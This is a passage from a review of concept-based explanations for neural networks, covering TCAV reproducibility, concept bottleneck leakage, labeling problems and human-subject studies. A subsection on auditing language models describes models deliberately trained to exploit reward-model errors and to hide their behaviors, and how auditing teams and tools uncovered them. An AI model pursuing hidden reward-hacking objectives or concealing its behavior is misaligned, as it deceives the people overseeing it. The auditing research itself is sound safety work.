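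Researchers studying large models may also be tempted to use labels that are easier to obtain. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) looks for medical concepts in 11 language models, using patient summaries that come with diagnosis codes. The paper warns that such codes often include entries copied from earlier visits or added for billing. A probe that predicts these codes well may have partly learned how hospitals keep records.

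*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses another AI model to label the pictures, which makes it possible to test tens of thousands of concepts. Doctors could not label pictures for that many concepts, and a short list of expected concepts would miss most unexpected shortcuts. But the labeling model's mistakes carry over into the probes. With so many concepts, some will also seem important by chance, so a high-ranked concept needs a further test before anyone treats it as a shortcut.

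### Do the results survive retraining?

Most of these studies explain a single trained network. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation stays the same when the network is retrained. The network detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second segments of day-long recordings from 84 people. It reached an AUROC of 0.976 on patients not included in its training data.

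Annotations in the database labeled three concepts: irregular time between heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats, and how close a piece was to a change in rhythm. The researchers computed TCAV scores for each concept at three depths in the network.

Heartbeats are more irregular during atrial fibrillation, so a probe for irregularity might simply detect the disorder, the same problem as in the melanoma example. To address this, Jennah and colleagues first refitted the CAVs using only pieces without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. Of the other three, one reversed direction, one stopped being significant, and one became significant.

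Then they trained the same design four more times on the same patients, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The table shows in how many networks each concept had a significant positive or negative association with predicting atrial fibrillation, after the control.

| Concept | Depth | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Classification in the study |
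|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Unstable |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Unstable |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Unstable |
| Rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicated |
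| Rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Unstable |

Jennah and colleagues count three combinations as replicated, two as inconclusive and four as unstable in direction. Their rule for replication requires a significant result in the original network, but one of the three, rhythm change at the middle depth, was not significant there. Under their rule it counts as inconclusive, which leaves two replications, both at the earliest depth, and three inconclusive results.

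The significance test within one network didn't detect this because it measured variation among CAVs rather than among networks. For each combination, it compared the scores of 200 CAVs, fitted on different samples of heartbeats, with those of CAVs fitted to random labels. Suppose the scores vary by about 0.1 from one sample to the next. The average of 200 scores then has a standard error of 0.1/√200 ≈ 0.007. If random differences in training raise the average by 0.1 in one network and lower it by 0.1 in another, each result is about 14 standard errors from the baseline, so both are highly significant but in opposite directions. Fitting more CAVs would make each average more precise but wouldn't help predict the result in another network.

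Despite the disagreement, each explanation may be right about its own network, because two networks may detect the same disorder equally well but combine information about timing in different ways. Or the CAVs may have picked up different correlated signals in each network. The researchers didn't change the activations, so they can't tell these possibilities apart. In either case, a hospital that replaces its model with a retrained version can't assume that the old explanation still applies.

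The study covers one network design, one database and three concepts. Five networks are enough to show that a significant concept score can reverse after retraining, but too few to estimate how often this happens, even for this design.

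## Does building a model around named concepts make its concepts trustworthy?

Researchers who probe a finished network need further experiments to find out whether the network uses what the probe found. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is instead built so that it has to use the concepts. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then computes its answer from those predictions. Kumar and Ahuja express a common view of such designs when they write that merging the explanation with the model "eliminates the need for faithfulness checks."

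### Two stages and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for modern networks. They resized one layer of an ordinary image network so that it had one activation per concept. If g is the part of the network up to that layer and f is the part after it, then

predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and answer ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee X-ray x, ĉ might contain scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing, and ŷ is the predicted severity of arthritis. The training data must include the true concept values c as well as the correct answer y.

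In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to compute the answer from their true values. When the model is in use, f receives predicted values instead, with errors that it never met in training. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

answer loss + λ × concept loss

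A small λ favors accurate answers over accurate concepts.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts that radiologists had graded, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The photographs come from CUB, now the standard test dataset for these models.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
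| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, and with joint training it increased error only slightly on the birds. It also reduced error when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 percent of the birds, while the jointly trained model misidentified 48 percent.

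The main attraction was that a person could correct the model. A radiologist who notices that a reported bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that value, and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels from the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No person made these corrections, and the researchers call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge an attribute. (Later studies, such as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, let people change the concepts themselves.)

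When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a very small λ, supplying the true concept values made its answers slightly worse. The second stage must have relied on something in the scores other than the concepts.

### How a concept score can carry a hint about the answer

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concept "has a tail", and every animal in the data has one. The concept can't help, because its true value is always "yes". But if the first stage outputs 0.62 for cats and 0.58 for dogs, the second stage can separate them perfectly with a cutoff at 0.60, even though a person would read both scores as "tail present".

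This hint barely raises the concept loss in training. The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score). A score of 0.60 for every animal gives a loss of 0.5108, while 0.62 for half of them and 0.58 for the other half gives an average of 0.5114. With the hint, the answer loss can fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to almost zero. Joint training therefore pushes the model to encode the class in the concept score.

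Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the set of yes-or-no concept values and ĉ is the set of exact scores. The formula measures how much the exact scores reduce uncertainty about the answer once the yes-or-no values are known. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the tail example leaks one bit, which is enough to determine the answer.

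In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training knee-grading models with a single concept each. A model that used only the concept should do about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. That predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across concepts. The joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50 for every concept, so its single concept score must have carried much more information about the grade than the concept itself did. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to the predictor's.

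Joint training isn't the only cause. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained a first stage on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They froze that stage and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were false for every picture, so accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. A 9 is likely to score a little higher than a 0, and the second stage can use such differences.

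Mahinpei and colleagues also replaced the concepts with meaningless random divisions of the pictures. Using 100 of these, a model could tell odd numbers from even ones with 92 percent accuracy when given exact scores and 78 percent when given yes-or-no values. A bottleneck model's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

### What the repairs cost

The obvious fix is to round every score to "yes" or "no" before passing it to the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as it should.

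Rounding can lower accuracy on real tasks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give two reasons in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The list of concepts may lack something the task requires, and a model that predicts each concept separately can produce impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. To prevent such combinations, they had the model predict the concepts one at a time, basing each prediction on the picture and the concepts already predicted.

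| Model for bird photographs | Species correct (%) | All 112 concepts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, exact scores, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Joint, exact scores, λ = 0.01 | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted separately | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted in sequence | 81.7 | 81.4 |

With λ at 0.01, the joint model identified most birds but almost never got all of a bird's attributes right. Rounding to yes-or-no values lowered accuracy by about three points. Predicting those values in sequence reduced the drop to one point but made training take about five times as long. Rounding may lower accuracy by more than these figures suggest, because the yes-or-no models had a more powerful second stage than the others. Corrections made the yes-or-no models more accurate and the joint models less accurate.

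To compensate for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that also feed into the answer. This recovered the accuracy of a leaky model, but only by letting the answer depend on information that nobody has named. If a user switches the side channel off, accuracy drops to what the named concepts support.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model without "scales" on its list, for example, will struggle to recognize reptiles. If a model's answer can depend only on the listed concepts, it will be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The model therefore needs some way to use information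 missing from the list, and the useful question is how to control that leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model's internal representation must contain the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information must be in the part that a correction changes. A correction then changes the concept without destroying the additional information. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that measures the error in the answer when every concept is set to its true value. He proves that minimizing this loss satisfies the first condition under certain assumptions. He only hypothesizes that it satisfies the second, because networks prefer simple solutions and reading a concept from the part that a correction changes is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

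He tested the idea on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts and 500 additional unnamed activations. The leaky model identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without the extra activations. Its concept predictions were almost as good (an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939), and it responded better to corrections. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.5. A leaky model trained without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the independent model.

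Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics must define "interpretable" before calling a leaky model less interpretable, since it does as well on the usual measures. Some object that users can't reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts. He replies that an incomplete list of concepts never explains everything, and that a partial explanation is still useful. He concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing. He also accepts as legitimate the worry that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts or make corrections fail on unfamiliar data, but he regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

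The experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The reply about reconstruction is less convincing. If a model has no leakage, a person can work out its answer from the displayed concepts even when the list is incomplete, and the missing concepts show up as wrong answers. The leaky model was right on at least a quarter of the pictures where the other model was wrong, presumably because it used information that none of the 22 concepts displays. The similar weights don't rule this out, because many small contributions from 500 activations can add up to more than five large ones.

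### Labels that describe the species instead of the picture

A bottleneck can also fail because of its labels. The attribute labels for individual bird photographs were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every picture of a crow is labelled "black wings". A sparrow photographed from behind can therefore be labelled "striped chest" even though its chest is out of sight.

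Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels match the labels for individual pictures only about 82 percent of the time, or 84 percent when the annotator was certain. A model that predicted only what each picture shows would therefore agree with the species labels about four times in five. The models of Koh and colleagues agreed with them about 97 percent of the time. Some of the mismatch comes from careless annotators, but the models most likely agree so often because they recognize the species and then fill in its usual attributes, rather than using the attributes to identify the species.

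Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this. Each species has its own fixed list of attributes, so a model that identifies the species can get all 112 right by looking them up. In Havasi and colleagues' experiment, the best yes-or-no model got the species right for 81.7 percent of pictures and every attribute right for 81.4 percent, as we would expect from such a lookup.

Saralajew and colleagues also estimated how accurately a model can identify bird species from the attributes alone. The best classifier given only the attribute labels for individual pictures identified 37.5 percent of the birds, although better labels might allow higher accuracy. When they restricted a network so that each concept score depended on one small patch of the picture, the accuracy of identifying species from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, the network often used the head to predict concepts about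 the body, wings and tail.

If a high score for "curved beak" has come to mean "probably one of these species", a person who corrects the score by looking at the beak gives the second stage a number with a different meaning from the one it learned. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so how much this mismatch matters is unknown.

Ordinary labeling mistakes can also reduce performance by as much as 25 percent, according to *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Correct labels can become wrong during training, for example when a random crop cuts off the tail that a label describes. The paper's alternative loss draws concept values from the model's own predictions and adjusts the model only when these differ from the labels. It improved results on three datasets, with and without added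 errors. It should help most with scattered mistakes, because a model can learn the pattern if every picture of a species has the same wrong label.

### Concepts supplied by other models

Labeling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent bottleneck models get the labels from vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 works on bottleneck models and separates the choice of what a concept means from the choice of how the model detects it, which researchers often merge. For example, a language model can suggest "curved beak" as a concept for birds, and a vision-language model such as CLIP can score how well each picture fits the phrase. The phrase defines the concept, but nobody has checked whether CLIP detects it accurately.

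The existing checks are discouraging. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* that CLIP often gets concepts wrong, even in pictures similar to those it was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues cite a study by Jeon and colleagues of concept bottleneck models built without human concept labels. In that study, deleting the part of the picture that a concept describes left 87 to 90 percent of the concept's score intact, so most of the score came from elsewhere.

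### Right diagnoses with wrong findings

A model can also reach the right answer from concepts that it got wrong. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) studied medical models that use one predicted finding at a time until they can make a diagnosis. Across five collections of medical images, 27.1 percent of the correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method rested on at least one wrong finding. For one skin lesion, three earlier methods all correctly answered "melanoma", so a test of diagnostic accuracy would count them as successes, even though each explanation included one or two false findings.

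Their own method, ReCAP, reduced the share to 9.6 percent and was also more accurate. It excludes findings for which the concept predictor has low confidence, selects those that best separate the possible diagnoses, and then drops any that don't affect the result. It uses fewer than half as many findings, which accounts for part of the improvement. If each finding had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, an explanation with six findings would contain an error 26 percent of the time, and one with three findings 14 percent.

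A bottleneck with no side channel has to compute its answer from the concept layer, whereas a probe can't guarantee that a finished network's answer depends on the concept. But a concept score, like a probe, can match its training labels without measuring the concept. Researchers therefore have to test it the same way, for example on pictures where the striped chest is hidden but the species is still easy to recognize.

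## Do concept explanations help people predict a model or find its faults?

Even when a model uses a concept and a probe measures it correctly, people may learn little about the model from being told this. Studies with people measure three kinds of success. Some test whether participants can recognize or name a concept they are shown. Others test simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing explanations of it. A few test whether participants can find a fault, such as a model's reliance on background snow to tell wolves from huskies. Recognition is the easiest of these to test, and several recent papers that propose a concept method test only that.

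### Recognizing a concept

Many newer methods discover concepts instead of probing for them. An algorithm splits the activations into recurring patterns, and researchers show people the pictures or parts of pictures that best fit each pattern. Most of these concepts have no names, so researchers need to check whether people can see what the pictures have in common.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) showed 58 participants a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five displayed concepts it matched. Participants were right 72 percent of the time with the paper's new method, 58 percent with an older one called ACE, and 34 percent with another called MCD, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Yet MCD was among the better methods at reproducing a model's answers in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark. The two studies used different setups, but together they suggest that concepts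 can account for a model's output fairly well and still be hard for people to recognize.

In a similar study, De Santis and colleagues asked 72 participants to pick the picture that completes a set, spot an intruder in a set, and name a set. Participants did better on the first two tasks with the new model's concepts than with an earlier model's, and the names they chose agreed more closely. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, had 38 volunteers rate how interpretable each concept was on a five-point scale. Among early-layer concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the relevant pixels marked, ratings were about half a point higher with them marked. Some of these concepts probably scored low by chance, and their ratings would have risen anyway with a second group of raters.

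None of these tasks involves the model's output. In the matching task, all five concepts came from the same class, so participants could succeed just by comparing pictures. To predict the output, a person has to find the concepts in a new picture, know how much each one counts for or against each class, and combine those amounts. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an explanation of "bedroom" in which a bed adds 4.2 points, a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. A room with all three scores 1.4, but a person who overlooks the bed arrives at −2.8. Recognizing sofas also isn't enough to know that they count against "bedroom".

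People may also agree on the wrong name. If a pattern responds to any dark circle, but the pictures it responds to most strongly all show cars, people will call it "wheel" and wrongly expect it not to respond to a frying pan.

### Predicting the model's answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed the test of prediction that later work on concepts adopted. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed the answers of about 720. Each participant studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with other pictures. One group saw only the answers while studying. Other groups also saw an explanation. A control group saw a heatmap that had nothing to do with the model, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention. Nobody saw explanations during the tests,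 because an explanation can give the answer away. The researchers scored each method by its utility:

utility = accuracy after studying explanations / accuracy after studying answers only

They used three pairs of classes. The first model separated huskies from wolves by the background. The second separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. For the husky-wolf and fox pairs, each model was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants who named the animal correctly would match the model's answers only half the time.

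Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heatmap but no concept explanations. Some helped with the dogs and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Standard measures of how faithful a heatmap is to the model did not predict which ones would help. The researchers suspected that heatmaps fail when the important regions of two classes look alike. For example, learning that the model relies on a fox's ears doesn't help much if you don't know what about the ears matters.

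*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to test whether concepts supply that missing information. Its method finds the concepts by breaking activations into parts. Participants saw picture crops illustrating each concept and, in the full version, maps of where the concepts appear. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, in percent.

| What participants studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
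|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Answers and an unrelated heatmap | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Answers and Grad-CAM heatmaps | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Answers and ACE concepts | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| Answers and CRAFT concepts | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| Answers and CRAFT concepts with maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

The gain is large for the dogs. Participants who saw the concepts with maps could predict a biased model almost perfectly after studying a handful of pictures. The model relied on the background, so learning to predict it largely meant discovering its fault.

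With the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw only the answers, and about as well as if they had guessed. Knowing what the model responds to was not enough to explain these failures. The groups that saw only answers or heatmaps come from the earlier study, so chance differences between participants in the two studies may explain some of the smaller gaps, but are very unlikely to explain the 33-point gap in the husky test.

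The same paper includes a recognition test, which makes the contrast clearer. Shown five crops from one class, one of which illustrated a different concept, 37 people without expertise found the odd one out 61 percent of the time, three times the rate of guessing. CRAFT's concepts were thus fairly easy to recognize, yet they did not help people predict the model's answers for foxes. (The recognition test used other pictures, so the fox concepts themselves may have been harder to recognize.)

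In Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, CRAFT's concepts matched the model's top class far better than they matched its probabilities. Participants who choose between two animals need only the top class, so an explanation can be good enough for that task and still be misleading about the rest of the model's output.

### How many concepts can people use?

CRAFT shows people a few concepts, but many explanations contain hundreds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people handle longer lists. They divided 125 online participants into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, these participants marked which concepts were present, and the computer used their marks to update the scores of four possible scenes. The fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene and no concepts. All participants then chose the scene they thought the model had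 predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognized (%) | Model's answer predicted (%) | Median seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

The concept groups had an advantage. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's answer if every concept is marked correctly, so participants who made no marking mistakes would have scored 100 percent. For these groups, the table reports how often the scene with the highest score, given their marks, matched the model's answer. The whole shortfall therefore came from mistakes in recognizing ordinary objects.

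Concept explanations had an advantage of at most 4.8 points over example pictures. With about 31 people in each group and standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the advantage is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People also took longer with concepts. Still, the explanations contained useful information, since guessing among four scenes would be right only 25 percent of the time.

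Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants which length they preferred, and showed them how often explanations of each length matched the model. Given five lengths, 28 percent of participants chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16, 21 percent chose 32 and only 6 percent chose 64. The researchers conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. This limit rests mainly on stated preferences, since no participant used explanations with 64 concepts, and people who used 32 predicted the model about as well as people who used 8. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for an error might accept a longer list if it were more accurate.

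### Can a language model stand in for the person?

Tests with people are too expensive for comparing dozens of methods, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in their place. The models being explained classify short texts, such as film reviews by sentiment or biographies by profession. A second language model, the simulator, receives a description of the task, sometimes with a list of concepts and their importance for each class. It may also receive example texts with the classifier's answers and the concepts behind each answer. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, which come without explanations. The baseline uses the same prompts with the concepts left out.

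The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of data, model and method for about seven dollars, using GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. The rankings of methods were consistent across simulators, and non-negative matrix factorization, which CRAFT also uses, came first overall. Poché and colleagues say such tests approximate studies with people and can show where one would be worth the money, but don't replace them.

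A follow-up with some of the same researchers found two ways for a simulator to do well without understanding the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used test texts on which the explained model was right half the time. A simulator that always gave the correct class would therefore score 50 percent. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70 percent when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70 percent, a simulator has to match at least 40 percent of the model's errors:

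0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The simulators had seen none of the model's answers, so they must have made many of the same mistakes on their own. Ambiguous texts probably mislead both. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the score. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2 percent.

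The original study addressed this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. The follow-up tested this remedy by adding a trivial method whose only concepts are the classes themselves, so it explains the answer "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". This method got the highest scores, although it reveals nothing about how the model recognizes surgeons. Poché and colleagues recommend including it in every such comparison and using more texts that the explained model gets wrong.

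If the gain remains after these controls, a simulator can show with few resources that an explanation contains information a capable reader could use to predict the model. But it can't show that people would find that information. Fatigue doesn't affect how a language model processes a list of 32 concepts, while participants in the photograph study fell more than 35 points short of perfect accuracy because they misjudged which concepts were in the picture. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a simulator may not use a good explanation when solving the task directly is easier.

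### Finding a fault that nobody mentioned

People usually want to predict a model to learn where it will go wrong. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested more directly whether explanations help people discover what a model relies on. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs, and arranged the training data so that color and the shape of the body blocks also helped distinguish them. They changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the trained network responded in a consistent direction to legs, color and shape, but not to background or posture.

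Each of 240 participants saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score. The second showed counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the score. The third showed concepts an algorithm had discovered, with the matching regions highlighted. Participants then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people left after the researchers excluded careless or confused responses.

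| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Color | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

People who saw concepts did worse than chance. Most of them thought that the background mattered and that color didn't. Judging by their comments, this may be because they expected the display to highlight the legs if the legs were important. It often highlighted the whole animal instead, which could also mean that the animal's color, shape or rotation mattered.

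Sixt and colleagues had expected concepts to do worst, because highlighting can't separate properties in the same place. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's score. The result is therefore strong evidence against this kind of display, but weaker evidence against concepts in general. With a probe fitted to the label "red animal", participants would at least have known which property it was meant to detect. Still, few concept methods have been tested against the sorted grid, a demanding baseline that requires no access to the network's activations.

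In this study, the questions told participants which five attributes to consider, but real users often get no such list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted misleading cues in training data and confirmed that the models relied on them. Then they measured how well three kinds of explanation reveal such a cue to a user who doesn't know what it is: heatmaps and similar attributions, concept activation, and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

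*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a way to measure this for any type of explanation, by comparing explanations of models that have learned a misleading cue with explanations of models that haven't. Detection requires a measurable difference between the two sets of explanations, but that may not be enough for a user who has only one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

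Differences in the bias, the method and the task may explain why the husky test seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues. Participants in the husky test learned to predict a biased model without any hint about its bias, but snow is easy to see in a picture crop, CRAFT finds its concepts without being told what to look for, and the task had only two classes and one simple rule. Blur has no outline and no obvious name, so people may look at a dozen blurred crops and notice only the dogs.

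The task is much easier for a user who already suspects blur. This user can collect blurred and sharp versions of the same pictures, fit a CAV, and test whether a step toward "blurred" raises the score of a class. Blurring some new pictures and checking whether the answers change is a more direct test and doesn't require a probe. Probes are most useful when a suspected property is hard to change in the input, as with a patient's illness in a hospital record.

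A user who doesn't already suspect that a model relies on blur has no reason to collect blurred pictures. Somebody has to choose and label the concepts for supervised probes, so the probes can't reveal a concept nobody chose, such as mucus in the breast cancer study by Gamble and colleagues. A missing concept may also make a different one look important. If portraits tend to have blurred backgrounds, a model that relies on blur can produce a high TCAV score for "face". The user then has a plausible answer and little reason to keep looking.

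### Auditing language models

Auditors of language models face the same difficulty, but with far more possible faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to secretly pursue high scores from the automatic scoring systems used in its training, including by exploiting those systems' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three discovered it. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behavior, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features without needing labeled data.

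The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The other three had both the model's weights and its training data, so the comparison can't show how much of their success came from looking inside the network. It also doesn't test concept probes. With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can see which features are active on a suspicious answer and then work out what they represent, without choosing a concept in advance. This avoids the main limitation of a supervised probe, but the auditor still has to recognize a feature and see why it matters. Participants in the picture studies often failed at these steps.

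*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with a different set of tools in each condition. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only exchange messages with the model. In the most effective of these, other language models write many varied prompts to draw out the hidden behavior, which helped more than concept probes did. Some tools produced good evidence by themselves but didn't improve the agent's conclusions. People might use the same evidence better or worse than the agent did, which a benchmark with AI investigators can't measure.

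## Do concept explanations improve decisions made with a model's help?

Most people who use a model want to make a good decision, whether or not they can predict the model or find its faults. A doctor who sees the findings behind a model's diagnosis may notice that one is wrong and reject the diagnosis. But the findings may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

To measure the effect of concepts on decisions, researchers need to compare people who work alone, people who see only the model's answer (label-only support), people who also see the concepts, and people who can also edit them. The label-only group shows how much of any benefit comes from the answer itself. That could be a lot in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, counted 87 studies that compared people working alone with people helped by AI, and 76 of them reported positive outcomes.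 Explanations had both good and bad effects.

The test items must also include some that the model gets wrong. If the model is right on a share r of the items, then

accuracy = r × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

If an explanation only makes people follow the model more often, their accuracy rises where the model is right and falls where it is wrong. Following a wrong answer is called overreliance, and it can increase even while overall accuracy improves. People can also feel more confident or trust a model more without making better decisions.

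### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues compared all four groups in two experiments with 705 participants. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items and never learned which answers were right.

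The model was a concept bottleneck model with six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Colored boxes showed which concepts the model had detected. Participants in the editing group could click a box to switch a concept on or off and see whether its answer changed. The model was wrong on two of each person's ten items, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80 percent.

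The table gives the average accuracy of each group, in percent.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none. On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people working alone, but the label-only group did not. Neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group in either experiment, so the sparrow result doesn't show that concepts helped more than the label alone.

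The experiments don't rule out a benefit either. On sparrows, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 1.4 times as high with editable concepts as with the model's answer alone. The reported standard error gives a 95 percent interval for this ratio of about 0.9 to 2.1, which includes both no benefit (a ratio of 1) and a considerable one.

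Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses from the emails because the model had no concept for a suspicious address. This affects how far the results apply, since people sorting a real inbox can see the addresses and may need the concepts less.

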